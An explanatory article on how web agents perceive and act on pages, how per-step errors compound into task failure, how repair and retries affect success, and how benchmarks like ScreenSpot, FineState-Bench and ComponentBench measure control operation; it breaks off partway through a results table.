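# How reliably web agents search, click and complete tasks on websites

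## What does a web agent do, and what counts as an atomic action?

A web agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by reading web pages and acting on them. It types into search boxes, clicks buttons, picks dates and submits forms on websites designed for people. Google, which sells access to models that can do this, suggests using them for data entry, testing web applications and comparing products across shops. Software can use a website more directly through an API, which lets one program call another, but APIs tend to cover only part of what a site offers. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a travel site that lets programs look up flights and prices through an API, but offers seat selection, extra baggage and refunds only through its web pages.

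A web agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, usually a large language model that also accepts images, chooses what to do. The harness is the software between the model and the browser. It sends the model a picture or description of the page and carries out the actions the model chooses. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* likens the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse.

### One task, step by step

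Suppose a user wants a hotel in Houston for two adults from March 23 to March 28. The harness opens a booking site, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a click on the destination box. The harness performs the click, waits for the page to settle and sends a new screenshot. The box now has a cursor in it, so the model's next action is to type "Houston". A list of suggestions drops down, and the model picks one. The calendar opens on the current month, so the agent pages forward to March, clicks 23, clicks 28, sets the number of guests and presses Search. When the results load, it reads the prices and returns an answer instead of another action. The agent may repeat this loop a dozen times, and each time it has to work out again what is on the page.

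The model's replies are short. In one of Google's examples, the model outputs a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a line explaining that the click is to select the search box and type the destination. Google's models give coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the size of the window, and the harness converts them to pixels. In a window 1440 pixels wide and 900 high, that click should land 648 pixels from the left edge and 108 from the top. If the harness converts the coordinates incorrectly, clicks can miss even when the model chose the right point.

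The model also needs some record of what it has already done. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent whose model receives, at every step, the task, the list of permitted actions, the full text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five most recent screenshots. When useful, the harness adds one sentence about what the last action did. The model no longer receives older screenshots, so a room rate that appeared only eight screenshots ago is lost unless the model wrote it down at the time.

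The survey *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the loop in general form. At step $t$, the agent collects an observation $o_t$ and retrieves what it needs from memory, $m_t$. The model then proposes an action, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$, some check validates the proposal, and the harness executes it, which changes the page and starts step $t+1$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution $\pi$, so the same agent may click different things on the same page at different times.

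Real agents differ from this picture in how many actions they take per turn. In OpenAI's newer guide, the model can return a batch of actions, such as clicking a search field and typing "penguin", and the harness runs the whole batch before taking the next screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, Claude models can now take several actions per turn too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends having the model write short programs, so that one call can include loops and conditions. A "step" may therefore involve far more work in one study than in another.

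A page can also change after the agent looks at it but before it acts. If a banner loads just after the screenshot and pushes the Search button down, the click lands on the banner. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that browsers do not yet let an outside agent check a page and act on it in one indivisible step.

### What the agent receives, and what it misses

Whoever builds an agent decides what the model receives and how it refers to the thing it wants to act on.

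Under pixel control, the model receives only a screenshot and answers with coordinates. In principle this works on any page a person could use, but the coordinates must be accurate and measured from an agreed starting point. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) measures from the top-left corner of the visible part of the page, and the same button has different coordinates in an image of the full page or in a shrunken screenshot. A screenshot also omits anything further down the page and any values that appear only when the pointer rests on a chart. Han reports that when a site uses the browser's built-in dropdown menu, the open list is missing from the screenshot because the browser draws it outside the page. An agent that clicks such a menu to choose "2 adults" gets back a screenshot in which the menu still looks closed.

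With Set-of-Marks, the harness draws a numbered label over each element that a user could operate, and the model replies with a number instead of having to aim at a point on the screen. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, suggest the added clutter and indirection as a possible reason why some strong models do better without the marks. On a calendar, for example, the cell for March 23 might be labelled 61, and the labels crowd the dates that the model has to read. If the harness fails to recognise an element as operable, the element gets no number and the model cannot select it.

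An agent can also work from text. Browsers produce an accessibility tree, a text description of a page's elements, for the screen readers that blind people use. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) defines it as a subset of the DOM, the page's full element tree, containing only the elements relevant to presenting the content. One text view in *SCUBA* (2025), a test built on Salesforce's business software, lists each element with a number, a type and a label. For example, item 2 is a text box for searching the settings, and item 10 is a button for viewing the profile.

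The accessibility tree is much less noisy than raw page code, but as *WEBSERV* (2025) notes, it depends on the site's support for accessibility. If a developer built the hotel calendar from unlabelled boxes, the tree may show the days as nameless entries. Guan and colleagues encountered this problem with window splitters, the thin bars that a user drags to resize two panes. An agent could move a splitter only if it appeared as a control in the agent's view.

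Raw page code contains nearly everything on a page, including much that visitors never notice, but it can still mislead. Han found sites that store digits, such as those in a price, as odd characters that only the site's own font displays as numbers, so an agent reading the code finds gibberish. Acting through the code works well for filling in fields, but Guan and colleagues found that it could not reproduce a genuine drag, such as moving a card between columns on a planning board.

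Many agents now combine these methods. NorthCUA's web agent accepts either element references or coordinates, and Anthropic's *Browser use tool* works through both page structure and screenshots. Element references come from a single reading of the page, so the number that referred to "Search" may refer to something else after the page changes. NorthCUA refreshes its references as the page changes to prevent this.

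The names of these methods do not always mean the same thing across studies. In ComponentBench, agents in the "AX-tree" condition receive a screenshot as well as the accessibility tree. That condition, Set-of-Marks and pixel control all run in one harness, so the three can be compared fairly. The fourth condition, the open-source framework Browser Use, has its own harness and may perform up to four basic actions per turn. A difference in results between Browser Use and the others could come from what the model receives, from the extra actions, or from both.

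### Three sizes of "atomic"

An atomic action is a basic operation that somebody has chosen to treat as one unit of a task. Researchers and companies choose units of very different sizes but use much the same word for all of them.

The smallest unit that could count as an atomic action is a single input event, such as a click, keystroke or scroll. OpenAI's list of events for its computer tool has nine entries, including drag, wait and screenshot. Not every entry is a single input, because "type" enters a whole string of text. Google's "type" can combine even more steps. The harness in Google's guide clicks the field, selects and deletes any existing text, enters the new text and, if asked, presses Enter. An agent using that action can't forget to clear an old date from the field, as it could if it had to request each input separately.

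The next unit is the operation of one control, which is a page element that a user operates, such as a button, a slider or a date picker. Setting the check-in date, for example, may take four or five inputs: open the calendar, move to March, click 23, perhaps press Apply. ComponentBench tests operations of this size. In one of its tasks, the page holds three similar small tables, and the agent must set two filters on the one labelled "Invoices" and then press that table's Apply button. People needed 2.7 steps on average for a ComponentBench task.

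Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, use a similar unit called a primitive. Each primitive, such as narrowing a list with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell, has a single purpose but may take several browser actions. They used a language model to label about 15,700 existing tasks, which produced 139 candidates. They merged and supplemented these into 46, then kept 37 after dropping the ones their annotators hardly used. Another team would presumably have produced a different list. Some harness builders make a control operation a single action. Han's agent has a "select" action that sets a dropdown's option directly, and *OpenApps* (2025) lists one as well. Choosing "2 adults" is therefore one action for one agent and three for another.

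The largest unit is the short command. When Amazon launched its Nova Act model in 2025, it used the term "atomic commands" for steps such as searching and checking out. Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the toolkit for that model, first presents the hotel task as one long instruction, then as a series of commands for an agent that struggles: search for hotels in Houston between two dates, sort by customer review, book the first one at $100 or less. The last command alone requires the agent to read a results page, judge prices and work through a booking form.

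Jiang and colleagues argue that agents should work with actions of this size, because the meaning of a click depends entirely on the page around it, whereas "search for flights with these criteria" means something by itself. They want websites to publish such operations as ready-made functions. Some test environments already offer similar actions. WebShop, a simulated store, has "search" and "purchase". In *LoWAgent* (2026), a test in low-resource languages, the agent takes exactly one action per step and the environment executes each "atomically", yet filling in and submitting an entire passenger form counts as one action.

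In an older computer science sense of the word, an operation is atomic if it either happens completely or does not happen at all. *Atomicity for Agents* uses the word this way. Very little that a web agent does would qualify. For example, a search command that fails can leave the form with the right city but the wrong dates.

The size of the unit matters because results at one size do not carry over to another. An agent can click accurately and still fail to set a date if it never presses Apply. Guan and colleagues saw similar failures in editable tables, where agents found the right row but did not switch it into editing mode, or did not save the change with the intended control. An agent that sets dates perfectly may still fail a search by putting the check-out date in the check-in field. A failed search also doesn't show which control the agent misused. The permitted actions also change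 what a test measures. Google removed the ready-made "search" and "navigate" actions for one of its evaluations, and scores with and without those actions measure different abilities, even on the same tasks.

### Doing it once and doing it every time

An agent is capable of a task if it can complete it at all, and reliable if it does so consistently across repeated attempts and changed conditions. One successful demonstration proves capability but is little evidence of reliability. If an agent books the right hotel on 80% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.2³) but about a 51% chance of succeeding all three times (0.8³). The first figure matters more when the agent can try again after a wrong booking, and the second when the room is non-refundable.

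The results vary partly because the model chooses its actions somewhat at random, as the $\sim$ in Xu's formula indicates, and partly because pages load at different speeds and change their layout. Amazon warns that any such irregularity can disrupt a long task, and advises developers who cannot get repeatable results to split the task into stages.

*OpenApps* defines reliability as the average distance between an agent's individual results and their mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i - \bar{r}|$, first on a fixed copy of an app and then across altered versions of it. Zero is the best possible value, but an agent that fails every time also scores zero, so the measure makes sense only alongside a success rate.

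### The kinds of test

In grounding tests, such as ScreenSpot, a model gets a screenshot and an instruction and must find the right element or point. Each task covers a single input event, such as a click, and ends before anything happens on the page. In control tests, such as ComponentBench, the agent must operate one control and leave the page in the right state. ComponentBench counts only committed changes, so selecting a date without confirming it is a failure.

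In a whole-task test, an agent attempts a task from start to finish. Some tests use copies or imitations of websites, which stay the same from one run to the next. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five such sites. Others use live websites, like Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks across 136 sites. Live sites are closer to what users face, but they change over time. By the time Han evaluated an agent on one live test, some of the published reference answers no longer matched the websites.

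MiniWeb, a test that Pham-Dinh and colleagues built from 65 imitation websites, combines two of these kinds. It covers whole tasks but also grades every primitive within them, and a task passes only if each required primitive passes. The main results for both MiniWeb and ComponentBench come from one run per agent. One run per task can show an agent's average ability, but not whether the agent would complete the same task again.

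## Why would basic actions matter more than headline scores?

Amazon made this argument when it launched Nova Act in March 2025. It wrote that the best models at the time completed 30% to 60% of the tasks in many browser benchmarks, and that agents working towards a broad goal still needed constant supervision. Amazon instead aimed to score above 90% on its own tests of date pickers, dropdowns and pop-ups, which trip up other models. Developers would then build long workflows out of short, dependable commands.

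Ordinary Python code joins the commands. It can type a password through Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers with code, or check the page between two commands. In the hotel task from the previous section, the code could stop the run if the search results showed the wrong dates, before the agent chose a room. Amazon told developers they would not have to watch a workflow once it ran properly, and demonstrated an agent that orders a salad every Tuesday.

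The scores that Amazon published at launch covered something narrower, which was mostly whether the model could find the right element on a screen:

| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text (text elements) | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon (visual elements) | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web (mixed elements) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

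Amazon called its performance on these benchmarks best in class, though both rivals beat Nova Act on GroundUI Web. Amazon ran all the tests itself with simple prompts, which it acknowledged could be refined further. The launch post gave no scores for date pickers, dropdowns or pop-ups, so outsiders could not check how well Nova Act handled them, which mattered most to the argument.

Stronger claims followed within the year. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* reported reliability above 90% on early customers' complete workflows, and described one instruction for registering people for public benefits that led to 93 agent steps. At the general release, Amazon's *Building AI agents that actually work* reported 90% reliability for workflows such as updating a customer record. *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act*, from Amazon's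 cloud division, AWS, put the figure at "over 90%".

These figures come from Amazon's own announcements of a product it sells. None of the three announcements gives the number of workflows or attempts behind the percentage. Nova Act can also hand a task to a person, and Amazon does not explain how it counted those runs. Customers probably also drop workflows that fail too often, which would raise the average of the rest.

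Amazon credits the improvement to its training. The model practises by trial and error in "gyms", imitations of travel sites, customer databases and project-management tools. Amazon also trains it together with its harness, the software that carries out its actions. Joint training could well help, since the model can learn the harness's quirks, but the announcements include no comparison with a model trained separately. In one customer story, Amazon's satellite internet business has the agent work through a website test once, then replays the recorded actions without the model until the interface changes.

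### How small errors add up

The case for basic actions rests on a short piece of probability. Suppose a task needs $n$ actions, and let $A_i$ mean that the agent gets action $i$ right. The chance of getting all of them right is

$$P(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance of getting the next action right when everything before it went right. If every factor equals the same number $p$, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then

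$$P(\text{task}) = p^n.$$

The table shows the resulting task success rates.

| Success per action | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

An agent that gets 95% of its actions right completes a 20-action task only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). To complete that task 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.5% of its actions right ($0.9^{1/20}$), which means cutting its errors from one in 20 actions to about one in 190.

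By the same arithmetic, Amazon's original target was rather low. If a booking involves a pop-up, two dropdowns and a date picker, and the agent handles each correctly 90% of the time, it gets through all four in 66% of attempts. It would need about 97.4% on each to reach 90% overall.

It is also hard to tell from a headline score what to fix. A 36% task success rate could come from tasks that take 20 actions, each with a 95% chance of success, or four actions, each with a 77% chance. It could also come from an agent that completes the same 36% of tasks every time and always fails the rest. More practice with calendars might help in the first two cases, but it wouldn't help in the third if the tasks the agent always fails have no calendars.

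The $p$ in the formula covers everything that can go wrong at a step, including a misread price or a poor choice of hotel, so the formula does not show how much clicking itself matters. Suppose an agent operates controls correctly 96% of the time and decides correctly what to do with them 99.9% of the time. Over 20 steps it succeeds on about 43% of tasks, and perfect control of the page would raise that to 98%. If the two numbers are swapped, the agent still succeeds on about 43% of tasks, but perfect control would raise that only to 44%. Small errors add up in both cases, and only measuring where they occur can show whether basic actions deserve the attention.

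A grounding test score can't be used directly as $p$ either. At Nova Act's 80.5% on GroundUI Web, an agent would get 20 clicks in a row right about 1% of the time, and at its rivals' scores, about 2% of the time. Yet the best models at the time completed 30% to 60% of whole tasks. Perhaps those tasks needed far fewer clicks, the test's elements were harder than those agents usually encounter, or the agents retried after missing.

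### What repair is worth

When people miss a button, they notice and click again. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failures. Its success rate per action then rises from $p$ to

$$p' = p + r(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, that gives $0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.99$. Over 20 actions, the agent succeeds about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$) instead of 36%, even though its clicks are no more accurate.

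When errors are rare, the formula comes close to $e^{-n(1-p)(1-r)}$, where $n(1-p)(1-r)$ is the expected number of unrepaired errors per task. In this example, that number is 1 without repair and 0.2 with it. Halving the error rate, halving the number of actions, or repairing half the errors would each have about the same effect. Amazon's design addresses all three factors by training the model on difficult controls, giving some actions to ordinary code, and having that code check the result. With repair alone, the agent that gets 95% of actions right would have to fix nearly nine in ten errors to complete 90% of 20-action tasks.

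The 80% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that repairing an error takes no extra actions. In practice, reopening a calendar and choosing the date again takes several, any of which can fail. An agent with a step limit can also run out of steps. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that when a fixed number of retries has to cover the whole task, a longer task leaves fewer retries for each step and produces more errors to repair.

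### When some websites are harder than others

The formula gives every action the same chance of success. On real websites that chance varies, which changes the answer even when the average stays the same.

Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of the sites it visits and gets 90% of its actions right on the other half, where the controls are awkward, so it averages 95% per action. On tasks of 20 actions, it completes all of those on the easy sites and 12% of those on the awkward ones, or 56% overall. The simple formula, 0.95^20, gives 36%. When errors cluster like this, whole tasks succeed more often than the average error rate suggests. *Grounded Scaling* gives the general rule, which also covers the opposite case, where steps tend to be reliable at different times and whole tasks succeed less often than the average rates suggest.

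The formula also treats every action as necessary, but many sites offer more than one way to do something. A shopper can find a kettle through the search box or the kitchen menu, and an agent that can read the whole list doesn't need to sort it by price. If one route fails, the agent loses only time, provided it notices and takes the other. Some actions matter more than others, such as entering a date, where an early mistake spoils every result that follows.

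Even so, the curve often fits. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues averaged over ten small agents, $p^n$ came within 3.8 points of the measured success rate at every task length, with $p$ at 62%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves for nine models on decision-making tasks, using 10,664 recorded attempts. A geometric curve like this one fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some task length and then failing more often. A developer could test such an agent on ten-step tasks and see no failures, even if it often fails on thirty-step tasks.

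### Does an agent have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The data came from METR, a research organisation that gave AI agents software and research tasks and recorded how long people needed for the same work. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, like a radioactive atom with a constant chance of decaying. If $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

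$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. It would reach 90% success only on tasks about a seventh as long as the first, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

The half-life model was a rough but reasonable fit. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Given the first figure, the half-life model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. Ord took the result as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They might be better than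 agents at correcting their mistakes, though Ord noted that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Hamilton (2026) soon corrected the model's constant failure rate by refitting the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, $\kappa$, for how the failure rate changes during a task. At $\kappa = 1$ the rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction and withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

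The correction matters most for short tasks, which include a lot of what people want from web agents. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. With $\kappa = 0.6$, that falls to about 3 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord found that it puts the 99% point at tasks about 20 times longer. Because the estimates differ so much, anyone who needs 99% reliability on a short booking task will have to measure it directly.

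Agents may not fail less often as a task goes on. In the example of easy and awkward sites, the agent fails on 5% of first actions but only about 1% of twenty-first actions, because most of the attempts still running by then are on easy sites. The agent has not improved on either kind of site. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when success declines gradually enough with task length, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Hamilton had already warned that longer tasks in the data also tend to be harder.

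Zhao then tested the effect of length more directly by giving two open reasoning models the same opening steps in a short task and in one with twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps in the longer task. The longer lists of information in the prompt were the largest cause. This makes it harder to predict whole-task success from tests of single controls, because an agent that sets a date correctly on a test page may do so less often in the middle of a long booking.

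### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with a more hopeful reading of the same formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the longest task it can complete with success rate $s$ has about

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For a 50% success rate, that means about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, going from 98% to 99% looks like the end of progress, and yet it doubles the length of task the agent can handle. This supports the idea that a small gain in basic actions can be worth a lot, as long as those actions are what fails.

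Sinha and colleagues did not expect the assumptions behind the formula to hold, so they designed an experiment to see how they fail. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. When they answered without reasoning first, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

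The models became less accurate over successive turns, and Sinha and colleagues suspected that they were copying their own errors. To test this, they put a chosen share of mistakes into the record of each model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long records, but they were just as prone to being misled by errors in them. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It violates the assumption that errors are independent, because one error makes the next more likely.

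Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while large models answering directly could not get past six. Telling models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the record helped, but that is risky for a web agent, which may need a price it saw ten pages ago.

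It is less clear how often this happens on websites. Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published set of failed attempts on WebShop, the simulated store, and judged that about 33% resembled self-conditioning. In one, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers call such judgements subjective, and an agent can also repeat itself like this because the site's search is bad. Their addition task also leaves out much of what a web agent faces, such as a choice of several correct routes, and it gives no credit for correcting a mistake.

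*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) responds to the pessimistic reading of this work with a study in which a model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Under the simple formula, even a 50% chance of finishing would need about 99.6% accuracy per call. The researchers achieved this partly by having the model repeat the elementary calculations and compare the answers. So errors do not impose a fixed limit on length, but the result is also what $p^n$ predicts for an agent with very accurate steps. Calculations are also easy to repeat without side effects, whereas pressing "Add to basket" three times to compare the results would add three items.

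### Why trying again helps less than it should

When attempts are independent, as in the earlier hotel example, at least one of three tries is very likely to succeed, so rerunning the agent looks like an easy substitute for improving its actions.

Retrying helps much less when the agent fails for the same reason each time. The agent that faces both easy and awkward sites succeeds on 56% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 92% of the time. The true figure is 66%, because the extra attempts go to tasks the agent is bad at, and each retry is on the same site, with the same awkward calendar.

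*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let $s$ be the average success rate, and let $\rho$ measure how alike the attempts at one task are, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always end the same way. If success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail shrinks roughly like

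$$k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{s(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

That is far slower than for independent attempts, where the probabilities multiply. With $s = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the chance of three failures in a row is 22%, compared with 6% for independent attempts. The chance of ten failures in a row is still 11%, compared with about one in 10,000.

Measurements show that repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's data and include correlation between repeated runs in their model. Zhao cites their finding that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected under independence. Those runs were on software tasks. For office work in a browser, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office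 work for AI agents is solved* (2026) attributes 29% to 54% of four models' losses to items they got wrong on every attempt.

A retry is more likely to help if something has changed. If a slow page caused the failure, loading it again may be enough. If the model cannot use the calendar, it needs another way to enter the date, or a person has to enter it. When an agent consistently fails on the same control, developers can find that control and fix it or work around it, which they could not do if the agent failed at random.

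### Actions that can't be undone

An agent's ability to fix a mistake also depends on whether the action can be reversed. If it picks the wrong date while booking a hotel, it can pick another, but once it has paid for the room, correcting the date depends on the hotel's refund policy.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds this difference into an agent that explores several possible routes through a website and backs out of bad ones. The agent treats scrolling, opening a dropdown or ticking a box as safe, because these change only the open page. Actions that change stored data, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, are "destructive". Before acting, the agent predicts whether an action is destructive. Most buttons and the Enter key count as potentially destructive, while links and buttons labelled "back" or "search" do not. Afterwards it checks what the browser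 sent to the site, because requests that only fetch data are usually harmless and those that submit or delete data usually are not. After a destructive action, the agent no longer returns to any earlier state and starts exploring again from the current page, so it delays such actions for as long as it can.

*Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) describes a similar rule. Its system steps backwards through reversible actions, but when it reaches an irreversible one, such as "Save", "Send" or a payment, it stops and makes a completely new plan from the last safe checkpoint. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a middle category for actions that can be compensated for but not undone. For example, an agent that has sent a mistaken notification can send a cancellation, but the recipient has still read the first message. Completed financial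 settlements count as irreversible.

In the earlier calculation, an irreversible action lowers the success rate only slightly, but it can make failure much more harmful. If the agent can repair mistakes in 19 of the 20 actions, raising each one's chance of success to 99%, but payment stays at 95%, the task succeeds 78% of the time instead of 82%. An agent that gives up before paying wastes a few minutes, while one that pays for the wrong week spends the user's money. If the agent can't tell whether a payment went through and tries again, it may pay for a second room. Payment also makes earlier mistakes permanent, so the most important check is just before the final click, when the agent can still correct the dates, the number of guests and the price.

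According to *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a claim that an agent can restore things requires a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a tested way of doing so, without harm to later work or effects outside the system. A cancel button on the site is therefore not enough. For example, if an agent cancels a correct hotel reservation by mistake and another guest takes the last room, the agent cannot recover the room by booking again.

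## Which page controls do agents fail to operate?

Agents have the most trouble with controls they must drag or set to an exact value, such as sliders, column edges and the cards on a planning board. They have the least trouble with buttons, links and tabs. The most detailed evidence comes from ComponentBench, which Guan and colleagues at Duke University and Amazon's AGI lab published in August 2026 to fill the gap between grounding tests and whole-task tests.

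### Pointing at the right element

ScreenSpot, a grounding test from 2024, has 1,272 tasks on desktop, mobile and web screenshots. General models did very badly at first. On web pages, GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, found the right text 9.2% of the time and the right icon 8.8% of the time, according to Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Web V1*, which collects published results. SeeClick, which the makers of ScreenSpot trained to read screens, scored 55.7% and 32.5%. By May 2026, UGround-V1-7B, a small open model, reached 93.5% and 86.9% with an add-on method. In mid-2026, Wizwand's *GUI Grounding* listed a best score of 96.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, a later version of the test, which leaves little room for improvement.

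ScreenSpot-Pro, from 2025, is harder. Its 1,581 tasks use high-resolution screens of professional software, where a toolbar button may take up a tiny part of the picture. Scores there have also risen quickly:

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.4% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2% | November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | November 2025 |
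| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | September 2026 |

The 2025 scores come from a Google model card that Kellogg (2025) transcribed, and the 2026 scores come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Each company was promoting a product, and the test conditions probably differed. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro*, a leaderboard on which all 20 results are self-reported, lists GPT-5.2 at 86.3%, well above the score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures are for models without tools, so a zoom tool could explain the difference. MAI-UI's *Why your AI Agent keeps misclicking* criticizes laboratories for rarely disclosing the image resolution, coordinate system, prompt or zoom tool behind their grounding scores. GPT-5.1's 3.5% may reflect the setup as much as the model, because a model that answers in the wrong coordinate system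 will miss almost every target.

Despite these doubts, the best models can now find most elements on a crowded screen, but a web agent must also operate the elements it finds.

### Hitting a control and setting its value

*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether a model can find a control and whether it can set it to an exact value. It has 2,209 tasks on still screenshots, 701 of them from websites. In one task, the model has to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. It must give two points, one anywhere on the slider and one on the exact spot that would produce the new value. That spot is about 2% of the screen's width.

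The next table gives results for two of the better models: UGround-7B, trained for grounding, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each cell shows how often the model hit the control, then how often it hit the exact spot.

| Control | UGround-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 82.1% / 0.0% | 54.7% / 11.6% |
| Dragging items into order | 73.3% / 6.7% | 70.0% / 3.3% |
| Checkbox | 72.2% / 30.6% | 69.4% / 22.2% |
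| Radio buttons | 67.6% / 61.8% | 91.2% / 67.6% |
| Stepper (plus and minus buttons) | 96.7% / 80.0% | 80.0% / 70.0% |

UGround-7B found four out of five sliders but set none of them. It did far better with steppers, which also change a number but only require clicking a button. Across all controls and platforms, it had the best average rate of reaching the exact value, at 22.8%.

Some of the failures came from locating the target inaccurately. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on web page tasks rose from 11.8% to 27.2% when it described its target and drew a box around it before acting.

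These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute figures are probably far too low for current ones. The test is also stricter than real use, because the model gets one attempt on a still picture and never sees the slider move. Some near misses may reflect uncertainty about the exact spot rather than model error, since two people who marked it independently typically drew boxes that overlapped by only 68%. For dropdowns and date pickers, the detailed results show 0% for every model, even at finding the control. This looks like missing data, so the test gives no reliable evidence about date pickers.

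### How ComponentBench works

In ComponentBench, agents operate working controls on live pages and can correct their mistakes within a 20-step limit. Guan and colleagues compiled the controls from accessibility guidelines and six libraries of ready-made parts for web developers. The list covers 97 types in 14 families, with 30 tasks for each type, or 2,910 in total. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions and Claude Code turned them into web pages. A person then did every task twice, which exposed broken pages and provided a human run for comparison. These runs took 4.8 seconds on average.

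In the task with three similar tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts each have their own filters and Apply button. The agent must filter Invoices, the middle table, to show late payments in euros. It has to open the payment-status filter and pick "Late", open the currency filter and pick "EUR", then press the Apply button for Invoices. A program checks that both filters have the right values, that the agent applied them with the right button, and that Orders and Payouts are still unfiltered.

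An agent that filters Orders by mistake, then switches to Invoices and filters it correctly, still fails unless it clears the filter on Orders. An agent also fails if it picks "Late" and "EUR" in the right table and does nothing more. Neither mistake would show up in a grounding test, because every click landed on a real control that does what the agent expected.

The test doesn't require agents to work out whether they have finished, which makes it more lenient. As soon as the page reaches the right state, it displays a success banner and the run ends. On a slider with no Apply button, an agent that lands on the right value by luck therefore passes immediately.

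### The same controls, seen differently

The researchers tested seven models. Six used each of the four ways of seeing and acting on a page, while UI-TARS, a small open model built for operating screens, used only screenshots.

| Model | Accessibility tree and screenshot | Set-of-Marks | Pixel control | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
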